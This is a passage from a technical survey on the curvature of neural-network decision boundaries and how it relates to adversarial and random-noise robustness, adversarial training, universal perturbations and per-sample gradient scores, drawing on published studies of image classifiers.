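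An older formula for boundary curvature projects the Hessian onto the tangent directions and divides by the gradient norm. It produces one eigenvalue per input dimension, including a spare zero for the normal direction, and is correct once that zero is removed. Paiton and colleagues report that the formula gives the wrong curvatures for a sphere, but the errors they report are exactly what the zero would cause. For a sphere of radius 0.1 in five dimensions, the four true curvatures are all 10. Counting the zero as a fifth curvature gives an average error of 2, which is the figure in the paper.

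### Boundaries made of flat pieces

The formula gives no useful number for a ReLU network. The network's scores are piecewise linear, so its boundary consists of flat facets that meet at creases. The curvature is zero on every facet and infinite at the creases. The boundary can still bend overall, just as a geodesic dome is round although its panels are flat.

One solution is to replace ReLU with a smooth activation function. Paiton and colleagues trained their network with ELU units and found that this had little effect on accuracy, with or without an attack. Another solution is to compare gradients at points a small distance apart, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did for the loss in 2018, but the result then depends on the distance chosen.

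Curvature can also be defined without derivatives. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016, *Robustness of classifiers*) find, on each side of every boundary point, the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely within one region. They keep the smaller of the two radii at each point. The curvature of the whole boundary is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere. This measure also responds to other parts of the boundary nearby. Two parallel flat sheets have no curvature in the usual sense, but a ball between them can't be wider than the gap, so the measure is positive. At a crease, no ball fits into the corner, so the curvature is infinite. The theorems based on this definition assume a smooth boundary.

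Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, use a flatness condition that allows creases in the boundary. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance D from the input, and two planes parallel to the boundary at that point lie at distances (1 − γ)D and (1 + γ)D from the input. The boundary is locally approximately flat if, within some larger ball around the input, everything before the nearer plane has the input's label and everything beyond the farther plane has a different one. The boundary can have any number of creases between the planes. If γ is zero, the boundary is exactly flat within the ball.

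### A limit at the nearest point

The sign of the curvature matters because the distance to the boundary limits how tightly the boundary can bend round an input, but not how tightly it can bend away. Suppose the boundary bends round the input with radius R at the nearest point. A boundary point a small distance s to the side is then closer in the forward direction by s²/(2R), and its squared distance from the input is about

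D² + s²(1 − D/R)

If R were smaller than D, this squared distance would be less than D², and another boundary point would be closer to the input than the nearest one. That is impossible, so the boundary's curvature towards the input at the nearest point is at most 1/D.

This gives some support to the claim by Ramesh and colleagues. At the point nearest an image, the boundary can bend tightly round the image only if the two are close. But we can't infer a large distance from flatness, because a boundary that is flat or bends away from the image can be at any distance.

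### Three boundaries at the same distance

Three simple boundaries, each at distance 1 from the input, show what bending changes. The first is a plane. The second is a sphere of radius 2 that encloses the input, with its centre 1 unit behind the input. The third is a sphere of radius 2 that encloses the other class, with its centre 3 units in front of the input.

A step of length r at angle θ from the shortest direction reaches the plane when r cos θ = 1. It reaches the sphere around the input when r² + 2r cos θ = 3, and the sphere around the other class when r² − 6r cos θ + 5 = 0. At 60 degrees, where cos θ = ½, the plane is 2.00 away and the sphere around the input is 1.30 away. The equation for the sphere around the other class has no real solution, so a step of any length in that direction misses it.

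| Angle from the shortest direction | Plane | Sphere around the input | Sphere around the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 37° | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.54 |
| 60° | 2.00 | 1.30 | never |
| 90° | never | 1.73 | never |
| 180° | never | 3.00 | never |

For epsilon below 1, none of the three inputs has an adversarial example in the l2 ball, and for epsilon above 1 all of them do. Once the nearest distance is fixed, curvature affects how many directions lead across the boundary but not whether any do. In three dimensions with epsilon = 1.5, about 17% of directions lead across the plane within the ball, compared with 38% for the sphere around the input and 10% for the sphere around the other class.

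An attack that finds the shortest direction succeeds equally well against all three boundaries, but one whose direction is slightly off does not. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, which isn't the l2-shortest direction unless all the gradient's entries have equal size. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the FGSM step makes an angle of about 37 degrees with the gradient. The step then needs an l2 length of 1.11, 1.25 or 1.54 to cross, depending on the boundary. So a weak attack could succeed more often on hard images than on easy ones because the boundary bends around the hard images more, even if both groups have the same margins.

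### Random noise

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to any given direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine of the angle between random noise and the shortest direction is typically about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. The 90-degree row of the table is therefore the relevant one for noise, and the three boundaries differ greatly there. Nearly all noise crosses the sphere around the input at a length of about 1.73, and almost none hits the sphere around the other class.

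A flat boundary lies between these extremes. Random noise of length r moves an input only r cos θ closer to the boundary, where θ is the angle between the noise and the shortest path to the boundary. To reach the boundary, the noise must therefore be roughly √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation, where d is the number of input dimensions. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved this scaling for linear classifiers. For CIFAR-10, the factor is about 55. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because some random directions run nearly parallel to the boundary. If the noise can be either added or subtracted, half of all random directions in CIFAR-10's input space reach the boundary within about 82 times the shortest distance to it.

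Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to curved boundaries and to semi-random noise, in which the attacker looks for the shortest successful perturbation within a randomly chosen m-dimensional subspace of the input space. With m = 1 this is random noise, and with m = d, the input dimension, it is an ordinary attack. Projecting the score gradient onto a random subspace leaves about √(m/d) of its length, so the attacker needs a perturbation longer by a factor of √(d/m).

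For curved boundaries their theorem has a condition. With κ for the boundary's curvature as measured by balls, and D for the distance to it,

κD ≤ (0.2 / ζ₂) × (m/d)

Then, with high probability,

0.875 √ζ₁ × √(d/m) ≤ (shortest perturbation in the subspace) / D ≤ 1.45 √ζ₂ × √(d/m)

ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on the accepted chance of failure, and both approach 1 as m grows. The proof places one ball on each side of the boundary, touching it at the nearest point. The true boundary must pass between the balls, so the attacker's perturbation is at least as long as it would be if the boundary were a sphere around the input, and at most as long as it would be if the boundary were a sphere around the other class. These spheres are the curved boundaries from the earlier example, with a much larger radius.

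For a two-class CIFAR-10 problem with m = 31, about a hundredth of the dimensions, and a failure probability of at most 20%, the condition requires a radius of curvature about 1,200 times the distance D. The theorem then puts the shortest perturbation between 6D and 23D, around the flat-boundary value of 10D. For purely random noise, the constants are so loose that the required radius is about 17 million times D. The sphere around the input gives a better idea of the radius needed. A step at right angles to the shortest direction reaches a sphere of radius R at √(2RD − D²), which exceeds 55D only if R is more than about 1,500D.

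Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images and a new random subspace for each image. When the subspace had a hundredth of the input dimensions, the smallest perturbation within it that changed the label was on average 10.4 to 11.0 times as large as the worst-case perturbation, close to the predicted 10. The boundaries of these networks are therefore nearly flat in most directions. A few sharply bent directions would hardly show up in this test, because a random subspace contains only a small part of each. But the theorem's condition limits the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary, so a network can violate it and still behave as predicted.

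The factor of √d also depends on the norm. When the boundary is flat and the noise is drawn uniformly from an l-infinity ball, Franceschi and colleagues prove that the factor is, up to constants, the l1 norm of the score gradient divided by its l2 norm. If only one pixel value affects the score, this ratio is 1 and random noise is about as dangerous as an attack. If the gradient points in a random direction, the ratio is about 0.8√d, or 44 for CIFAR-10. The same result holds for approximately flat boundaries, with the gradient taken at the nearest boundary point and the lower limit multiplied by 1 − γ. Franceschi and colleagues also cover Gaussian noise that is correlated between pixels, which is more dangerous when more of its strength lies along the normal to the boundary.

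### Estimating the distance from errors in noise

The link between noise and distance can also be used in reverse, to estimate an input's margin without a gradient. Suppose one adds Gaussian noise to an image, with an independent change of standard deviation σ to each pixel value. If the boundary is flat, only the component of the noise along the normal matters, and that component is itself normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The share of noisy copies that the network misclassifies therefore fixes the distance:

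distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and its value at 1% is −2.33. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, which means there is an error at a distance of 0.23 from the original image. The noisy CIFAR-10 images are about 5.54 from the original, 24 times as far.

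This estimate uses only the network's labels, so rescaled scores and saturation cannot affect it. It also reveals some cases of gradient masking. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that earlier work had broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

Curvature can make the rule badly wrong, as the three boundaries show. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.43 causes a 1% error rate when the boundary is the plane, and the rule gives the correct distance of 1. For the sphere around the input, σ = 0.030 is enough to cause the same error rate, and the rule gives a distance of 0.07. For the sphere around the other class, no σ produces a 1% error rate, so the rule gives no distance, even though an adversarial example lies just over 1 unit away.

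Spheres are an extreme case because they bend in every direction. In general, noise moves the image by about σ in each tangent direction, and a boundary with principal curvature κ_i in that direction comes closer by ½κ_iσ² on average. The total shift is ½σ² times the sum of the principal curvatures. With σ = 0.1 and a distance of 0.23, an average curvature of 0.0015 over 3,071 directions shifts the boundary by a tenth of its distance. Positive and negative curvatures cancel in the sum, so the flat rule could hold closely for a boundary that bends strongly round the input in ten directions and equally strongly away from it in ten others.

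Ford and colleagues tested the rule on trained networks by finding, for each test image, the noise level σ that gives a 1% error rate and the nearest error PGD could find. Most results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to what a flat boundary predicts. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks deviated the most, and the errors PGD found were farther away than the noise results implied. This could happen because the boundary bends around the images or because PGD missed the nearest errors. An adversarially trained MNIST network broke the rule more clearly, because it resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise. The plotted results are medians over groups of 50 images, so they support the rule for typical images more than for any particular one.

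In one of their examples, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The flat rule puts the poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246, reasonably close to the 0.189 at which an attack aimed at that class found an error. But an attack free to choose any class found an error at 0.024, where the network labelled the image as an indri, a kind of lemur. An estimate based on errors into one class does not measure the distance to another.

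For a boundary of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if the error rate in noise is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate). This limit is the same as in the flat rule, but it applies to the noisy copies instead of the original image. With the sphere around the input and σ = 0.030, the typical noisy copy is 0.055 from the boundary, within the limit of 0.07, while the original image is 1 unit away. Errors in noise therefore prove that noisy images are easy to attack, but they prove this for the clean image only if the boundary is nearly flat.

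Georgiev, Franken and Mukherjee (2021), in *Heating Up Decision Boundaries*, point out that only a flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, but a boundary can come close and still have small bends. They use Brownian motion, a continuous random path, and record whether the path touches the boundary anywhere along it. Sampling with ordinary noise checks only the endpoint, so it can miss a thin spike of the wrong class that the path would cross. The probability of touching the boundary also distinguishes a plane from a cylinder around the input at the same distance. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained to resist attack or noise had boundaries that looked flatter by the isoperimetric measure, but the probability of touching the boundary did not approach the value for a flat one. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that small bends and pockets remain.

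### Directions that many images share

Random noise averages over all directions, so it can miss a few in which the boundary bends sharply. Universal perturbations exploit such directions. Each is a single small change that alters the label of most images it is added to, unlike an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which an attacker computes for one image. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) examines what shape of boundary makes universal perturbations possible.

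The analysis starts with flat boundaries. If the boundary normals near different images all lie close to an m-dimensional subspace, a random vector from that subspace crosses most boundaries once its length is of order √m times the distance from the image to the boundary, provided it can be added to some images and subtracted from others. A linear classifier with ten classes has normals in a nine-dimensional subspace, so the factor is about 3 instead of 55. In deep networks, however, the normals span many more dimensions than there are classes, so the flat model predicts universal perturbations much longer than the ones that work.

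Boundaries that bend round the images explain the difference. Suppose the nearest boundary point is 1 unit away and the boundary bends round the image with a radius of 10 in some tangent direction v. A step along v never reaches a flat boundary, but it reaches this one after about 4.4 units, and a step in the opposite direction does so too. If the boundary bends this way along the same v for most images, adding one vector changes most of the labels. The theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assumes an m-dimensional subspace in which the boundary has a curvature of at least κ round most images, in most of the subspace's directions. With every image at a distance of 1, a universal perturbation then exists with a length of approximately

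1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ

To find such a subspace, they took 100 training images and LeNet, a small CIFAR-10 network. For each image they located the nearest boundary point and computed the Hessian of the score gap there, restricted to the tangent directions. They averaged the Hessians and kept the directions with the largest positive curvature. Then they drew random vectors from this subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the length that ordinary random noise needs to fool the network on most images. When the subspace had few dimensions, these vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of the held-out validation images. The earlier algorithm for universal perturbations did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals were much less effective, which is good evidence that the bending of the boundary, and not just shared normals, is responsible for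 the label changes.

The score gradient does not reveal these directions. A step at right angles to the gradient leaves a linear score unchanged, so the linearised distance to the boundary in that direction is infinite, even when the boundary bends round the image and the step crosses it after a few units. A universal perturbation must still be at least as long as an image's margin to change its label, but two images with the same margin and the same score gradient can respond differently to the same perturbation.

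Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest making networks more robust by suppressing the shared curved directions. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) computed the curved directions separately for each class and moved images along them in several networks. Along the most positively curved directions, a step either way pushed images into the class. For example, adding a faint diamond pattern to an image of a deer changed its classification to frog. Negatively curved directions pushed images out of the class, and flat directions had almost no effect. The networks also relied on the same curved directions to classify ordinary images. Jetley and colleagues therefore conclude that suppressing a network's response to these directions must reduce its accuracy somewhat, at least while networks depend on the features they currently learn.

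## What measurements of trained networks show about boundary curvature

How much curvature matters in practice depends on how strongly the boundaries of trained networks bend, in how many directions, and which way. Early studies measured the curvature of the loss in networks before and after training on adversarial examples. Loss curvature is easier to compute than boundary curvature but isn't the same thing.

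### Loss curvature before and after adversarial fine-tuning

In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They fine-tuned them on adversarial examples made with DeepFool, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. They did this instead of adversarial training from scratch to isolate the effect of the adversarial examples.

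They then computed the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input at 100 random test images. For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian has 3,072 eigenvalues. An eigenvalue near zero means the loss gradient hardly changes along the corresponding direction. In the original networks, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. Fine-tuning shrank the large ones considerably on both data sets.

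This drop could occur without the boundary becoming flatter. With two classes and a linear score F, the boundary is flat, but the log loss still has a curvature of σ(F)σ(−F)‖∇F‖² along the gradient. Dividing the score gradient by three at the same value of F would reduce the loss curvature ninefold without changing the boundary's shape.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also drew slices through input space, each containing the direction to the nearest boundary point and one random direction. After fine-tuning, the boundary in these slices was flatter and farther from the image. This is more direct evidence, but random slices show how the boundary curves in typical directions and can miss a few directions in which it bends sharply.

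### Why one step fails where twenty succeed

The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is large on the ordinary network and small after fine-tuning, which reflects the same change in curvature. The table gives the accuracy of the two CIFAR-10 networks under four attacks at epsilon = 4/255.

| Attack | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool (l-infinity) | 11.0% | 57.5% |
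| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

FGSM sets the direction of every pixel from the gradient at the original image. If the gradient turns along the way, some pixels end up moving in the wrong direction. Suppose an attack can change two pixel values by up to 1 each, and changes of a and b raise the loss by

a + 0.1b − ab

At the image, the loss has a slope of 1 in a and 0.1 in b. Both slopes are positive, so FGSM raises both values to the limit, where the loss has risen by only 0.1. But once a exceeds 0.1, the slope in b is negative, and the attack should lower b. PGD with steps of 0.25 recomputes the slopes at each step, reverses b after the first, and reaches a = 1, b = −1 after six. The loss has then risen by 1.9. Without the curvature term ab, both attacks would end at the same point, with a rise of 1.1.

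Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call it somewhat paradoxical that the fine-tuned network is more robust than the original but also easier to attack, in that a simple attack does almost as well as a complex one.

The gap between the attacks measures how much the gradient turns inside the ball, so it is evidence about score curvature and not directly about boundary curvature. Multiplying a linear score by a positive function that varies across input space leaves the boundary flat but can turn the gradient by a large angle away from the boundary. FGSM could then fail badly despite the flat boundary.

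### How few directions are curved

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, measured boundary curvature directly in two small CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN (Network in Network). For each of 1,000 validation images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed the principal curvatures there. The large majority were close to zero, but the boundary curved noticeably in the few remaining directions, with both positive and negative curvatures.

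Many images share these highly curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues took the most curved directions at 100 training images and identified those the images had in common. Near 1,000 unseen images, the boundary also bent far more along the leading shared directions than along random ones. Displayed as images, the shared directions are small, localised stripe patterns.

The first 200 shared directions span about 6.5% of the input dimensions, so a random perturbation should have about 0.25 of its length in this subspace. Fawzi and colleagues measured that value for random perturbations, compared with 0.64 in LeNet and 0.60 in NiN for adversarial perturbations, and only about 0.1 for the difference between two random images. Noise inside the subspace also changed many more labels than equally strong noise perpendicular to it.

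Adversarial perturbations can lie so much in the curved directions because the subspace pools directions from many images. Near any one image, the shortest perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary and the principal directions run along it, but a direction that runs along the boundary there can point towards the boundary near another image.

The shared directions also carry over between networks to some extent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the subspace of positively curved directions separately for LeNet and NiN and found that the two overlapped much more than random subspaces would. This helps explain why a universal perturbation made for one network often works on another. The bending also extends beyond the immediate surroundings of the boundary point. Jetley and colleagues found that a class's score kept rising as they moved images further along its most positively curved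 direction.

Fawzi and colleagues also report that the curvatures skew negative, but it is unclear which way this bends the boundary. The preprint, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), describes the average curvature near natural images as negative, but its table gives a positive average for 97% of these images on LeNet. Its curvature formula and detection algorithm also subtract the two classes' scores in opposite orders. The study is therefore good evidence that few directions are curved, but not good evidence about whether the boundary mostly bends around the images or away from them.

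The sign of the average curvature is at least consistent from image to image. DeepFool moves an image just past the boundary, so the sign should reverse when the curvature is measured from the other side. The sign alone correctly identified 97% of original and 96% of perturbed images on LeNet, and 94% and 93% on NiN. On GoogLeNet, a detector based on this idea was more than 95% accurate at its best threshold. Its accuracy fell when Fawzi and colleagues made the perturbations two or five times as long, as expected, since the test depends on the image being close to the boundary.

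### Fifty directions to the boundary

Paiton and colleagues later published a more detailed study of distance and curvature. They used two CIFAR-10 architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version (epsilon = 0.5). They measured distances around 100 test images, ten per class, that the networks classified correctly.

For each image x, an optimiser looks for a short perturbation δ that changes the label, by minimising

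1 / (cross-entropy loss at x + δ) + c‖δ‖

The first term favours perturbations that raise the loss, and the second favours short ones. A binary search sets the weight c, and the perturbed image must stay within the valid pixel range. The optimiser then looks for more short perturbations, up to 50 in total, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. It may miss the shortest one at any stage, so each length is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary in the directions still available.

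Paiton and colleagues report accuracy against perturbations of a given length along each of the first ten directions. Dividing this by the clean accuracy gives how many images out of 100 had the boundary within that length.

| l2 distance | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
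| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images. The abstract says that it reduces boundary distances, but the measurements and the main text show the opposite. In the ordinary network, the boundary was still within 0.25 along the tenth direction for 89 of the 100 images. The distance grew more and more slowly as the search added directions, with most of the increase in the first few.

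Given this pattern, the boundary of an ordinary network probably bends or has several separate sheets within a short distance of the image. If the boundary were a single plane, no direction at right angles to the shortest perturbation would reach it. With one plane for each of the nine rival classes, an exact search would find at most nine directions. The optimiser found 50 for every CIFAR-10 image. An inexact search could find some extra directions, but the perturbations along them would tend to be much longer. This is compatible with Fawzi and colleagues' finding that most directions are flat, since 50 directions are less than 2% of the 3,072.

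To see what happens between these directions, Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random directions in the space spanned by the first few, then repeated this as they added more of the original directions. They used a binary search to find the boundary along each sampled direction. The distance to the boundary changed smoothly as the subspace grew, although in some cases the boundary was much farther away between the original directions than along them.

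They use these results to reject two older explanations of adversarial examples, that the examples sit in small isolated pockets or that they come from sharp protrusions of the boundary. The boundary was usually close even in directions that mixed several adversarial directions. If pockets or protrusions were the whole explanation, most of these mixtures would miss them, and the boundary would be far away.

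There is good evidence that adversarial examples don't occur only in small pockets, but it doesn't rule such pockets out. A binary search finds one crossing on a line and can skip a thin region of another class closer to the image. Paiton and colleagues also counted only boundary points within the valid pixel range, which covered as few as 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. So there could still be small pockets near the images, like those Georgiev and colleagues inferred from random paths.

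### The size and sign of the curvature

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature for 50 of the images, at the boundary points along the first ten directions. At each point, they computed the principal curvatures in the full input space and within two kinds of smaller subspace, one spanned by random directions and the other by the adversarial directions from the search.

The curvatures were notably larger in the adversarial subspaces than in the random ones. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial perturbations lie disproportionately in curved directions, so the boundary looks flatter in random slices than it would to an attacker. The average curvature was also larger at boundary points between an image and its adversarial examples than at those between two test images.

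Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, more strongly close to the images. The difference between the two training methods was larger in adversarial subspaces than in random ones. These measurements of the boundary support the 2018 conclusion, which was based on measurements of the loss, that adversarial training reduces curvature.

Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. In the ordinary networks, the average curvature near the images tended to be negative, so the boundary bent away from them on average. This was true in both the adversarial subspaces and the full input space.

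A boundary that bends away from the image can still be close to it in 50 perpendicular directions if it forms many separate bulges that point towards the image, like pillars around a person standing among them. Each pillar's surface curves away from the person, but there is a pillar nearby in many directions. This shape would also explain why the boundary was sometimes much farther away between the original directions. That effect was weaker in the adversarially trained networks, whose boundaries were flatter.

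Searching for the nearest boundary points probably contributes to the negative average, because the nearest point on a bulge is its tip, where the boundary bends away from the image. At the nearest point overall, curvature towards the image can't exceed one divided by the distance to the image, while curvature away from it has no such limit. So the negative average describes the boundary at the points most useful to an attacker and may not hold elsewhere.

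The signs of the curvatures are also less certain than their sizes. Paiton and colleagues state that positive curvature means the boundary bends round the input, and their general derivation agrees. But their formula for computing the curvatures treats the boundary as a height above a flat surface, and reversing the height axis reverses every sign without changing the sizes. The reported signs are therefore right only if the code set the axis direction consistently.

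The training method affected boundary distance much more than the architecture did. The two ordinary networks had very similar boundary distances. Of the two adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet had somewhat more distant boundaries, but this difference was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. The curvature results were also similar for the WideResNet, although Paiton and colleagues could test only ten images and eight directions for it.

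The same experiments on MNIST gave similar results across five random seeds. The curvatures were smaller overall than on CIFAR-10, but the adversarially trained MNIST network had a more curved boundary within adversarial subspaces than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. The flatness of the boundary that adversarial training produces therefore depends on the data.

Adversarial training also changed which classes lay nearby. For eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the 50 directions led to a more even mix of other classes in the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in the ordinary one. The same was true for six classes in the WideResNet. The boundary around an image therefore often consists of surfaces shared with several other classes, and the curvature at a point on one surface provides little information about the others.

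### Does a flatter boundary mean a more distant one?

These experiments show that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter and moves it farther from the inputs, but not that the flattening causes the added distance. Training on perturbed images could do both separately, or push the boundary away and flatten it as a side effect. Comparing two training methods can't distinguish these possibilities. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to do so by penalising curvature during training, which gives stronger evidence because it changes the curvature itself.

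Some of the connection may also be a matter of scale. If the whole pattern of regions around an image were stretched to ten times its size, every boundary would be ten times farther away and every curvature would be a tenth as large, but the shape would be the same. Separating a change of shape from a change of scale would require comparing the product of curvature and distance at each boundary point, but Paiton and colleagues report the two separately.

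A flat boundary can be closer to the data than a more complex one. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) built a data set of 10,000 points with 100 dimensions and two classes. The first feature is +ε for one class and −ε for the other, where ε is small. Along the second feature, the classes alternate every 10 units. The other 98 dimensions contain only noise. A network can separate the classes with one flat boundary across the first feature, or with a series of boundaries across the second.

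The single flat boundary is simpler, but every point is only about ε away from it, while the alternating boundaries can be up to 5 units from the points. For ε below 0.2 the networks relied almost entirely on the alternating pattern, and above 0.5 they switched to the flat boundary, although it was much closer to the points. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases. A simpler boundary is therefore not necessarily farther from the points, which calls for caution in interpreting the two-dimensional example of Ramesh and colleagues, where training on easy points gave a simpler boundary.

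The claim about easy samples also depends on whether low-gradient images are closest to flatter parts of the boundary, which none of these studies tested. They compared networks or averaged over the images within one network. A direct test would compute each image's gradient norm in a single network, find the nearest boundary point, and check whether the curvature there increases with the norm.

### How the margin depends on direction

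The distance to the boundary also varies greatly with direction, for reasons other than curvature. In a simpler data set with only one useful feature, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found a median margin of 2.5 along that feature and 12.4 in the space perpendicular to it. The median margin rose to 27.9 when they restricted the search to a random three-dimensional subspace, which contains only a small part of the useful direction. It was 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the useful feature.

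*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studied a similar restriction on ImageNet, by allowing PGD to change only a random selection of the input values of a ResNet-50. For an attack in the l_p norm, with p greater than 1, its success depended on

epsilon × (share of input dimensions available)^(1/q)

where 1/p + 1/q = 1. An attack limited to a quarter of the dimensions therefore needs about four times the epsilon in the l-infinity norm, or twice the epsilon in the l2 norm. A simple linear model predicts the same relationship. So for randomly chosen dimensions the network behaves roughly as if its score were linear, even if the boundary bends sharply in a few particular directions.

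For real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins by spatial frequency, using a version of DeepFool that could change the image only within a narrow band of frequencies. Low frequencies are broad, smooth changes across the image, and high frequencies are fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, ordinary networks had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the margins were more even across frequencies.

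To test whether the data or the architecture produced this pattern, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern of margins largely swapped too. When they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, the new network became almost insensitive to high-frequency changes, while its accuracy on the original test images fell by only about three percentage points. Networks therefore seem to place boundaries mainly along features that help separate the training classes.

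Adversarial training increased the margins in all bands, but most at high frequencies. This is surprising because the perturbations used to train CIFAR-10 networks were mainly low-frequency, with hardly any fine detail. Moving training images slightly in one set of directions pushed the boundary far away in others. A single average distance or curvature for the network does not show these differences.

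Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also showed that the boundary near a training image can depend strongly on that image. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 of its training images with adversarial versions that kept the correct labels, and trained it a little longer. The boundary around those 100 images moved much farther away in the direction of the original perturbation, while the boundary around 1,000 unchanged training images moved far less. Test accuracy stayed at 90%. A large margin at a training image may be a local effect of training on that image, so it is weak evidence about the margins of similar images the network has never seen.

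## Do samples with small gradients resist attack?

Most of the evidence linking small gradients to robustness compares whole networks, but Ramesh and colleagues make a claim about individual images. They claim that, within one network, images with a low AIGN should lie farther from the boundary and survive more attacks. Testing this requires a gradient score and a measure of vulnerability for each image.

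### What an average over training measures

AIGN includes the early epochs, so it mainly reflects how quickly the network learned an image, and saturation late in training has little effect on it. Ramesh and colleagues compare two ImageNet photographs of peacocks. The gradient norm of the typical one falls early and stays low, while that of the unusual one stays high for much longer. This difference could be invisible in the gradients at the end of training, when both norms may be tiny.

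The two readings can rank images in opposite orders. Suppose two images each have a gradient norm of 1 until the network learns them. The network learns the first after 5 epochs, and its norm then stays at 0.02. It learns the second after 30 epochs but becomes more confident about it, so the norm drops to 0.001. At epoch 100, the second image's gradient is smaller by a factor of 20, but its AIGN is 0.30, compared with 0.07 for the first. The second image's AIGN would fall below the first's only after about 1,300 epochs.

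There is also a mathematical reason why the input gradient shrinks once a network has fitted an image. Let W be the weight matrix of a fully connected first layer, and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. The input gradient is Wᵀδ and the weight gradient is δxᵀ, so

‖input gradient‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖weight gradient‖ / ‖x‖

where ‖W‖ is the layer's largest stretching factor. When an image's own weight gradient is close to zero, its input gradient must be small too, wherever the boundary lies. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for its analysis of image generators.

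A linear classifier shows how the speed of learning could be related to the margin. In each epoch, all images have the same score gradient, so the size of the loss gradient ranks correctly classified images by their distance from that epoch's boundary. If the boundary hardly moves after the first few epochs, AIGN gives nearly the right order for the finished classifier. If it moves a lot, AIGN also reflects distances from earlier boundaries. In a deep network, the score gradients also differ between images and change during training.

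### Earlier scores for hard samples

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) introduced almost the same score, called loss-sensitivity, to study memorisation rather than robustness. A network memorises an example when it gets the label right only because that example was in the training set. Loss-sensitivity is the l1 norm of the loss gradient at a training example, averaged over training steps. The l2 norm gave very similar results.

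The standard memorisation score, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) defines it, is the probability that a network trained on all the data labels an example correctly, minus the same probability for a network trained without that example. If these probabilities are 98% and 30%, the score is 0.68. Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, cite earlier findings that networks are most likely to memorise outliers, rare examples and mislabelled ones.

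Retraining a network for every example takes far too much compute, so researchers use substitutes. One is the cumulative sample loss, the example's loss averaged over all epochs. Another is input loss curvature, which Garg and Roy used in 2023 to choose training images and Ravikumar and colleagues linked to memorisation in 2024. Ramesh and colleagues build on both papers, and on a 2025 paper by Ravikumar and colleagues about estimating memorisation with little compute.

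These substitutes are closely related to AIGN. Consider a two-class network with a score that is linear near the image, and suppose it classifies the image correctly and with confidence. In any one epoch, with curvature measured by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues,

loss ≈ exp(−F)

loss-gradient norm ≈ exp(−F) × ‖∇F‖

loss curvature ≈ exp(−F) × ‖∇F‖²

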